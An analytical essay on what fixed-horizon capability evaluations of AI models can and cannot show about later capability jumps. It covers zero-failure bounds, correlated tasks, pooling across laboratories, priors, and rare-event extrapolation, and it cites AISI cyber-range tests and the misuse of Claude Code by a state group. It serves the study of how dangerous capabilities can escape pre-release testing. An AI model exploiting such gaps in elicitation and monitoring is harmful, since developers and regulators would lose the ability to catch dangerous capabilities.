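# What fixed-horizon capability evaluations can establish about rare late-stage improvements

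## What a fixed-horizon evaluation is, and what can happen after it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when the system or its users try to succeed. AI developers run these tests on their models before release, and government institutes and outside evaluators run them too. Many of the tests cover abilities that could clearly cause harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Decisions can depend on the results. In a request for research proposals due in April 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy described "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific action if a system reaches a stated level of capability, such as pausing the training of more powerful models or improving its security.

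Such a promise depends on somebody noticing that the system has reached the level. But a test covers one version of a system, on one date, with limited effort, and people keep using the system, and often improving it, for months afterward. Open Philanthropy compared capability evaluations to snapshots for this reason. A snapshot can still give some information about the near future, but it is less obvious how much it gives about sudden and unusual gains.

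### How testers run an evaluation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) describes the procedure for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. These evaluators first write down why they are testing and what ability they mean to measure, then choose tasks.

The tasks should be held out, meaning that the developer has kept them out of the system's training, because a model may score higher on questions it has already seen. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, followed this rule in a study of agents built on GPT-4. It dropped some tasks because its staff had used them to develop the agents or could not confirm that they were unseen. METR could still only say that it believed the remaining tasks were absent from OpenAI's training data.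 NIST, the US standards institute, is launching a programme that tests volunteered models on blind data inside a closed environment, which addresses the same problem by controlling access.

The next step is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a system's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or let several copies of it criticise one another. Much of this happens in the harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Testers who skip elicitation risk reporting a score well below what a skilled user could get.

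Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the final score rises have partly fitted the prompt to the particular tasks in the test. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using a handful of tasks for exploring, roughly 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is over, for the reported result. These percentages are a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of tasks in each set is what matters.

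Then the testers run the model, preferably several times on each task, because its outputs vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. A program checks the answers where possible. Another language model grades the rest against written criteria, and people check a sample of its grades. The testers also read the logs, since the model may have refused a task, misread it, or found a solution file left there by mistake. They record the exact model version and settings. Finally, the developer compares the score with its threshold. The Network's document excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so it doesn't explain what a score below the threshold implies about capabilities next month.

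### Three limits

"Fixed-horizon" is a term from statistics. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, explain it for A/B tests, the experiments in which a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors. In a fixed-horizon test, the experimenter chooses the number of observations *n* beforehand, waits for all of them, and decides once. If there is no difference between the pages, the chance of wrongly declaring one stays at or below a chosen level α, often 5%. In a sequential test, the experimenter may use the data to decide when to stop. Some people run a fixed-horizon test but check the results every day and stop at the first significant one. With 10,000 observations, this "peeking" can more than double the rate of false alarms, and the rate reaches 100% if the test can continue indefinitely. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) use "fixed-horizon" in the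 same sense in *Let Them Peek*, and criticize the method for forcing teams to wait for the planned end even when early data point strongly one way.

For AI systems, a fixed-horizon evaluation here means one whose limits the testers set in advance: the number of attempts, the test-time budget (the tokens or money a system may use on a task), and the date and version tested. In METR's study, for example, agents attempted each of 195 tasks once, or three times if the task belonged to a family of fewer than ten similar tasks. They could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per task, and they ran on named releases, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

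The limit on attempts matters most for abilities that work only occasionally. A model that solves a task one time in fifty will nearly always fail a single attempt, but it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. That may be enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked.

How much the budget matters depends on the model. METR found that its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have helped little. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length benefit much more from extra computation, so a plateau measured on an older model is poor evidence about a newer one.

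The analogy with statistics fails here because the date and version have no real counterpart in A/B testing. Johari and colleagues assume that all observations come from one unchanging source, so collecting more of them at any time brings the experimenter closer to the truth about that source. Running more tasks in March brings the testers closer to the truth about the March version, but the statistical guarantee does not cover other versions.

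### Routes to a late-stage improvement

A late-stage improvement is a gain that arrives after the developer has fixed the version under test. It can happen in roughly four ways. The developer can train the same model further. The developer can also apply new post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run and teaches a model to follow instructions or act as an agent. This can make a large difference. In METR's study, the simplest agent solved 5% of tasks with the raw GPT-4 and 30% with the June 2023 release. The developer or an outsider can also build a better harness or spend more on each task. Finally, either can connect the model to data or tools that the testers never had.

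Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, focus on gains that need no advance in the underlying model. They call these "non-model gains" and sort them into three main classes.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when a model is run. DeepSeek-V3.2 reportedly beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A new way of combining a model's own answers brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

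*Systems gain* comes from what people build around a finished model, including tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents, and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. The paper's main example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It became the first such agent to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outsiders can do this too. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own operations.

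*Asset gain* comes from things few people have, such as classified lists of software vulnerabilities, unpublished data on pathogens, or a government's private range for practising cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues admit they can't say how large these gains are, because the assets are secret and outsiders can't measure their effect.

The classes don't line up exactly with the four routes. Further training of the base model and standard post-training fall outside "non-model gains", although either can raise a score after the test. The paper also mentions continual learning, in which a model's internal parameters keep changing while people use it. Current language models are largely static, partly because learning new things tends to damage old skills. If models began to learn continually, "the version tested" would no longer refer to a fixed model.

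Goemans and colleagues argue that such gains weaken testing before release, mostly because a harness costs much less than training a model. Safety rules built around a model assume that training computation and data largely determine what it can do, and that the few companies able to pay for training can therefore find the dangers first. But once somebody publishes how to build a harness, anyone can copy it. Complicated harnesses also become more effective as models improve, so the number of combinations a developer would have to test before release keeps growing. Inference gain adds a further problem, because extra computation lets weaker open models, which nobody can recall, catch up with safeguarded ones.

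The paper considers the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit, and it grants that many celebrated harnesses ran on the best models of their day. It replies that gains that take few resources let more people do something dangerous, even if the limit stays the same. This seems right as a point about policy, but it concedes a lot about whether one tested model could jump past a threshold, because a firm limit would restrict the jump. The examples are also all successes. Nobody has counted the harnesses that people tried and abandoned, so the examples show that late gains happen but not how often.

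### The chance of a jump

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Tern and tests it on computer-security tasks on 1 March. The testers have 400 tasks, of which they use 300 for tuning and hold out 100. Each held-out task requires Tern to break into a simulated company network without help. Tern gets one attempt per task, two million tokens per attempt, and a plain harness with a command line. It solves none of the 100. The developer has promised stricter security if the model ever solves 20 in 100, and will test it again on 1 September. Tern's predecessor also solved none, so the trend suggests little change by then, although these scores would not show progress short of a complete break-in.

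Call the date of the test *T*, the wait until the next one *h*, and the gain that would matter *J*. For Tern, *h* is six months and *J* is 20 percentage points. Write *ŝ* for the score that the testers found, and *A* for the best score that anyone has got out of the model, further-trained versions included, on tasks of the same kind by the date *T* + *h*. The question is the size of this probability:

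P( *A* − *ŝ* ≥ *J*, given the result at *T* )

A gain that large would be a capability jump, a gain over a short period much larger than the previous trend predicts. As a matter of bookkeeping it has three parts:

*A* − *ŝ* = (*s* − *ŝ*) + *c* × *g* + *m*

The true score of the tested setup, *s*, is the share of tasks that Tern would solve if the testers could keep testing forever with the same version, harness, budget and number of attempts. The elicitation gap, *g*, is the difference between the score found in testing and the best score reachable with existing methods, but the formula measures it from *s* instead so that luck in the choice of tasks isn't counted twice. The fraction *c* is the part of the gap that somebody closes before September. The term *m* is the gain from methods that nobody had invented at *T*.

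Statistical methods can put an upper bound on *s*. A score of 0 out of 100 does not prove that *s* is zero, but it rules out large values at a stated level of confidence, and a score of zero on more tasks would rule out smaller values too. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. The formula requires accuracy on the wider population. Applying the result to real company networks adds further uncertainty, because nobody drew them at random from the population that supplied the test.

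Adding more tasks does not reduce *g*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim without an account of how testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, argue that a model's success on a task proves it has an ability, but failure proves very little, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of the model. Evaluations therefore give only lower bounds on capability.

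This is hard to dispute as a claim about everything a model could conceivably do, but it is less convincing once one asks who is doing the eliciting. Barnett and Thiergart allow that testers could in principle assess misuse if they were reliably better than the attackers. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. Goemans and colleagues describe a similar shift among developers, from asking what a model is capable of to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. That version of the gap already includes an *h*. Under it, further training by a known recipe belongs to *g* for anyone who can afford the training and has access to the model, and is out of reach for everyone else.

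The test provides almost no information about *m*. Developers often hope that easier "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous ones and serve as a warning, and many leave a safety margin below the dangerous level to allow for later gains. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model could go from precursor to dangerous abilities between two tests, and that a single improvement in method could raise both at once. Estimating how likely this is in any given six months requires the historical record of such improvements, which results on a hundred break-in tasks don't provide.

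A later score alone doesn't show whether testers could have found the improvement earlier. Suppose Tern solves 25 out of 100 tasks on 1 September. If the gain came from a harness that anyone could have downloaded in February, a more thorough search in March might have found it. But if it came from a training method first published in June, the testers hadn't overlooked anything, and testing Tern on five times as many tasks would not have warned them.

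## What failed attempts on held-out tasks can bound

Tern failed all 100 of its held-out tasks. If its true success rate on tasks of this kind is *p*, and failing one task doesn't change its chances on the next, then its chance of failing *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a true rate of 20% would fail 100 in a row about twice in ten billion tests. A model with a true rate of 1% would do so 37% of the time, so the testers can't rule out that rate.

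The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which an unbroken run of failures becomes a 5% event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
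|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Tern's developer promised stricter security at a solve rate of 20%, and a bound of 3% is well below that. Even 14 straight failures would have put the bound under 20%. The "95%" describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty when used repeatedly. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that Tern's own rate is below 3%. To calculate that probability, testers would have to state what they believed about the rate before the test.

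Doctors use the same formula for small trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none of them loses any hearing, the doctors can say with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. For an AI system, the thoroughness of the search depends on elicitation, which *n* doesn't measure.

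The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects that turn up only after the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Similarly, a developer who sees ten failures in ten tasks can't rule out a 26% success rate, but has no reason to think that this is the model's actual rate.

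### Related tasks

The formula counts every task as a fresh piece of evidence, and test tasks rarely are. Suppose Tern's 100 tasks come in 20 families of five, and each family uses one kind of network with small variations. If Tern fails the first task in a family, it will probably fail the other four for the same reason. Survey statisticians handle this with a correction:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

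Here *k* is the number of tasks per family, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). With *ρ* at 0.5, Tern's 100 tasks count as about 33 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3% to 8.6%. With *ρ* at 1, they count as 20, and the bound is 14%. The developer can still rule out a rate of 20%. But if the same tasks came in five families of twenty and *ρ* were 1, the effective sample would be five and the bound would be 45%.

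The testers can't estimate *ρ* from Tern's results, because 100 failures contain no variation to measure. They would have to use a value estimated from other models that solved some of the tasks. Resampling the results, a common way to get error bars, has the same problem, because every resample would also contain only failures.

Software engineers found by experiment how strong this kind of dependence can be. In the 1980s some of them hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. The scheme depends on the versions failing on different inputs. In the best-known test, described in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence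 would predict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this can happen even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

If the hard part of a long task comes early, a model may fail before the evaluation tests its later skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated network AISI uses to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so AISI warns that the result doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking operational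 technology. Any number of failures there would have bounded its ability to get through those sections and little else.

When failures share an obstacle, the dependence between them weakens the bound and also makes a large, sudden gain more plausible. If all 100 of Tern's failures come from one weakness, such as losing track of passwords it has already found, then one fix could turn many of them into successes at once.

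### One network range, two checkpoints

An attack on AISI's other simulated network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a company's systems. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In the April tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all ten of its attempts, but by the formula above, its true completion rate could have been as high as 26%.

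AISI then received a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, reports that this checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. This result is very relevant to concerns about late-stage improvement because the success rate apparently doubled within weeks, without a new model release.

When some attempts succeed, the exact 95% interval has both a lower and an upper limit. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the upper limit is the completion rate at which three or fewer successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which three or more would. This interval is about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, it is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so a single completion rate of 45%, for example, could easily have produced both results.

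Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. With the total fixed at nine successes in twenty runs, Fisher's exact test gives a 37% chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 if the checkpoints were equally good. Since the older checkpoint succeeded three times, the newer one would have needed at least nine successes in its ten attempts for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

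A test this small would usually miss a real improvement as well. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each checkpoint would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. The standard formula for the number of runs needed per checkpoint, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

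where *p₁* is 0.3, *p₂* is 0.6 and *p̄* is their average, 0.45. This gives 42 runs each, and Fisher's stricter test needs nearer 50. At up to 100 million tokens a run, 84 runs could use 8.4 billion tokens, which is presumably part of the reason that testers stop at ten.

Cooling Tower provides other evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. AISI doesn't give the number of attempts by the earlier checkpoint, but if it was also ten, chance alone could again produce a difference this large (about 21% of the time). The three completions prove that the newer checkpoint can finish that range, but nobody has proved that the earlier one couldn't. AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model "can also meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". That is plainly true of the estimates,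 but the twenty runs on The Last Ones don't establish how much of the change was in the model.

Counting steps would give more information about each run than recording only whether it finished, which treats an attempt that stops at step 5 the same as one that stops at step 31. The first checkpoint averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. But ten runs of 32 steps are not 320 independent trials, since a run that never gets past step 5 never attempts the other 27. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser score for the same range that groups the steps into nine milestones. Even with that score, the whole run remains the natural unit for comparing two checkpoints.

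All of these runs also took place on one network. More runs would give a more precise success rate for The Last Ones at that token budget, but little information about another company's network. For its set of shorter tasks, AISI does account for error from the choice of tasks, by resampling both the tasks and the runs in 1,000 artificial repeats of the test. Only six tasks in that set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. By the zero-success formula, applied here to failures, solving six out of six tasks is compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on long tasks in general, however often the testers repeat each one. The model would have to solve 14 out of 14 different long tasks to put the lower bound above 80%, the success rate AISI uses to measure how long a task a model can handle.

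Barnett and Thiergart accept predictions of this kind as long as the new tasks come from the same set as the old ones. Real company networks fall outside that set, and many are harder targets than AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Counting half-years instead of tasks

Everything so far concerns *s*, the true score of the version and setup that the testers ran. A capability jump happens during the model's development, so bounding the chance of one requires a count of development periods. We can use six-month periods and call a period quiet if no jump of size *J* occurs in it. If every period has the same chance *q* of a jump, independent of the other periods, the earlier formula applies with *q* in place of *p*.

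Bounding *q* at 1% with 95% confidence requires observing 299 quiet periods, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. At two periods a year, that would take about 150 years.

Tern and its predecessor both scored zero, so its developer has seen one quiet period, which puts the upper bound at 95%. Ten quiet periods, which would take five years, would lower it to 26%. Increasing the number of tasks in the March test from 100 to 10,000 would not change either figure.

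Testing every month doesn't help with this either. A 1% chance per half-year is about 0.17% per month, and bounding that takes almost 1,800 months without a jump, which is again about 150 years. The bound depends on the total time observed. After *T* years without a jump, the upper bound on the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a jump happens, given that it hasn't happened yet) is about 3/*T* per year. Frequent testing has other uses, mainly finding a jump soon after it happens.

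The figure of 150 years also assumes that the tests at each end of a period would reveal any jump between them. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints show how strong this assumption is. If each period's tests have a chance *d* of catching a jump, the bound on *q* becomes about 3/(*d* × *n*). With 80% power, the developer would need around 373 periods with no detected jump, or 187 years. If the test compared only ten runs with ten, and the jump were from 30% to 60%, it would take more than a thousand years, because many jumps would go undetected with so few attempts.

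None of this is evidence that *q* is above 1%. It could be far lower, and no realistic period of waiting would confirm it.

People who test self-driving cars face the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a death rate up to about 210 times the human one.

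The required mileage is lowest when the cars kill no one. If they do kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution in such calculations, because it is inaccurate when crashes are few. That may affect the larger estimates, but the 275 million miles come from the exact formula.

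A carmaker can shorten the wait by adding cars. A thousand cars would finish the 275 million miles in about 15 months. One could try to shorten the 150 years in the same way, by adding together the quiet periods of many AI laboratories.

### Pooling laboratories

Ten laboratories would take 15 years to accumulate 299 quiet periods between them, and thirty would take five. This would make a useful bound attainable, provided the laboratories' periods can be added together.

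Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft software. If a flight-control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They considered this hopeless, since they thought the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. But dividing the time by the number of copies is valid, because every copy runs the same program under the same conditions.

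Laboratories differ, but pooling them requires exchangeability, the assumption that future cases come from the same process as the observed ones, so that it doesn't matter which laboratory or year a quiet period came from. This assumption fails in several ways.

Laboratories tend to progress together because they read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff. A better training method published in June may lead to jumps at all ten laboratories by December, and all ten may stay quiet if nobody publishes one. The correction for related tasks therefore applies here too. With a correlation of 0.3 between laboratories in the same half-year, ten quiet laboratories count as 2.7 independent ones, and the wait for a 1% bound rises from 15 years to about 55. With perfect correlation, the wait is 150 years, the same as for a single laboratory. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration,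 and the real correlation could not be measured from a long run of quiet periods.

Laboratories also differ, so a year without a late-stage improvement at a company that fine-tunes small models is weak evidence about a company with a hundred times the computing power. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the equivalent argument in software, where a firm says its new product is safe because its earlier products were. They identify two sources of error. The firm has only a sample of past products, and the new product may not belong to the population that supplied the sample, because it has some important feature that the earlier ones lacked. More data shrinks the first error but not the second. Assessing the second would require a measure of how similar two products are, and they say none exists for software. It is hard to see what the measure would be for two laboratories' training methods.

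The rate of progress also changes over time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Six months of progress multiplies task length by about 1.7 at the first rate and about 2.4 at the second. Six months without a success during slow progress would therefore lead us to underestimate the chance of a success in six months of fast progress, and if progress slowed again, we would make the opposite error. Butler and Finelli note that estimating a failure rate takes even more testing when the rate varies over time, because testers have to estimate a separate value for each point in time.

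The pooled record also includes a possible jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. If they count as one jump, the number of periods needed for a 1% bound rises from 299 to 473. How often jumps have occurred in longer records is a separate empirical question. If the data contained several jumps, one would estimate their frequency instead of using the zero-event formula.

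Pooling still helps. Ten laboratories that all went five years without a jump would supply 100 laboratory-periods. With the correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to 27 independent ones and give an upper bound of about 10% per period. If the laboratories were otherwise comparable and the pace steady, that would be enough to reject a claim that jumps arrive every other year at a typical laboratory, but the bound would still be far above 1%.

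### How far the prior decides

The confidence bound uses only the count of quiet periods. Bayesian statistics adds a prior, a description of what someone believed about *q* before seeing any of them. For a chance per period the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, with two settings *a* and *b* that work like imaginary earlier observations of *a* jumps and *b* quiet periods. After *n* real quiet periods, the probability of a jump in the next one is:

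*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

If *a* and *b* are both 1, every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the formula becomes 1/(*n* + 2). The table compares this prior with three others. The second is also commonly used to express ignorance. The third suits someone who thinks jumps are very rare, and the fourth suits someone who expects one every two or three years.

| Prior | Chance of a jump before any data | After 10 quiet periods (5 years) | After 299 quiet periods (150 years) |
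|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.33% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.17% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 10% | 0.65% |

After five quiet years, the highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, and the estimate that began at 1% has barely changed. After 150 years, all four are below 1% but still differ. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier bounds, because each is an average over the possible values of *q*, whereas a confidence bound is a limit. For example, someone with the first prior reaches 1% after 98 quiet periods, or 49 years, while a 95% bound of 1% takes three times as long.

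The choice of prior hardly matters for the test of Tern itself. If the same four priors describe Tern's success rate on break-in tasks, then after 100 failures its chance of succeeding on the next task is between 0.5% and 1.8% under all of them. The developer's threshold is 20%, so all four people would agree that the March version is below it, though they would still disagree about September.

Littlewood and Strigini treat time as continuous, which suits a hazard rate better. Write *λ* for the rate, and let the prior be a Gamma distribution with settings *a* and *b*. After a time *t₀* without a failure, the probability of lasting a further time *t* is:

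((*b* + *t₀*) / (*b* + *t₀* + *t*))ᵃ

With a prior meant to represent ignorance, this reduces to *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*). A system that has run without failure for time *t₀* therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. For a developer that has gone five years without a jump, the formula gives a 9% chance of one in the next six months.

They then ask what someone would have to believe in advance to reach a strong conclusion from a short test. In their example, the person must already hold nearly the same belief before the test. The requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. A prior with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2 just satisfies the requirement after a test with no failures, but it already implies a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises that chance to 50%. With *a* at 0.5, the starting chance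 has to be 49.9%, so the test adds almost nothing.

This problem comes from a shortage of evidence, which no choice of formula can fix, so it is little reason to distrust the Bayesian method. The confidence bound avoids it only by giving no useful limit. Littlewood and Strigini say that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong, and they insist that a strong prior needs a scientific basis.

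Starting from total ignorance may be unrealistic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock, whose calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. The post argues that nobody builds such a car without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what one could already claim. But it defends the crude calculation for one purpose, which is to identify claims that are certainly too optimistic because they would fail even under ideal conditions, with nothing changing between test and use. The 150 years are useful in the same way. They show that a developer who says testing has shown the chance of a jump to be under 1% is wrong even on the most favourable assumptions.

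The objection is a good one for cars, because engineers can point to redundant brakes and years of work on each component. It is less clear what the comparable evidence would be for capability jumps. A developer might argue that it has frozen the model, or that nobody outside can fine-tune it, and either would be a real reason to start with a low *q*. Apart from such arguments, a prior has to come from the record of past jumps or from an understanding of why they happen.

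Changing the system also invalidates some of the evidence already collected. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, so the possible increase in unreliability has no limit. The only way they see to regain confidence through testing is to run the new version for a long time without trouble. Aircraft and reactor software may stay unchanged for years, so its operators can accumulate that time, but the developer of a language model may change its post-training or harness every few weeks.

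Regulators mostly stopped asking engineers for failure probabilities that couldn't be demonstrated. The certification document for airliner software said that available methods couldn't estimate the probability of errors with enough confidence, so it gave guidance on good practice instead of setting a numerical requirement. Britain's nuclear industry had a guideline to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 demands, however well it has performed. Designers therefore had to add separate protection that didn't depend on the software.

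## Estimating rare events that testing has not yet seen

The zero-failure bound treats every failure alike, even though a model that fails a task might still succeed on it one time in a hundred or one time in a billion. Testers can sometimes measure this probability. Extreme-value extrapolation uses such measurements to predict how much the highest success probability will rise as people send more queries. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of outcomes seen only once to predict how often new ones will appear.

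Most of this work on language models concerns harmful answers that a model usually refuses to give. Refusing is different from lacking a skill, so applying the results to a system like Tern takes some care.

### Measuring small probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, picking the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most reliable of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

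Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They first adjusted the model's internal activations to make it less inclined to refuse. Then they sampled *k* answers from the adjusted model and corrected for the adjustment:

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if a second language model judges the answer *x* harmful and 0 if not, *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the adjusted model's. If the adjusted model is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers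 from ordinary sampling would include no harmful one about 95% of the time, and the 3/*n* rule would then give an upper bound of 0.6%, sixty times the true rate.

This technique would be hard to apply to Tern's break-in tasks. It needs an adjusted model that succeeds more often than the original, which is easy to make when the original has the ability but declines to use it. If Tern's testers knew how to adjust Tern to break into networks, they would already have found the improvement they were worried about. The correction also multiplies a ratio for every word the model writes, and the product can become very erratic over a long attempt. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without extended reasoning and leave longer interactions to future work. They also needed access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

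The testers could run Tern a hundred times on each of the 100 tasks, which would use up to 20 billion tokens at two million tokens an attempt. Tern would probably still fail all hundred attempts at a task that it solves one time in 10,000.

### A line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. Suppose testers have measured *p* for each of a few hundred queries. The team, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, wanted to predict from such measurements the highest *p* among the many thousands of queries that users would send after release.

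They convert each probability to a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

With natural logarithms, a *p* of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit, so it is easier to extrapolate than a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

The extrapolation rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, partly by analogy with the way a model's error falls as its training grows. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, a Gumbel pattern implies that for high scores

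log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

with *a* negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and ignore the others, since the behaviour of ordinary queries may have little to do with that of the worst ones.

To forecast for *n* queries, they find the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

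The paper prints the last line with log *n* − *b*, which doesn't follow from the line above it. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% starts at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. A line through those two points has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. (A real fit would use all ten of the highest scores.)

| Share of queries above this level | Elicitation probability | Source |
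|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
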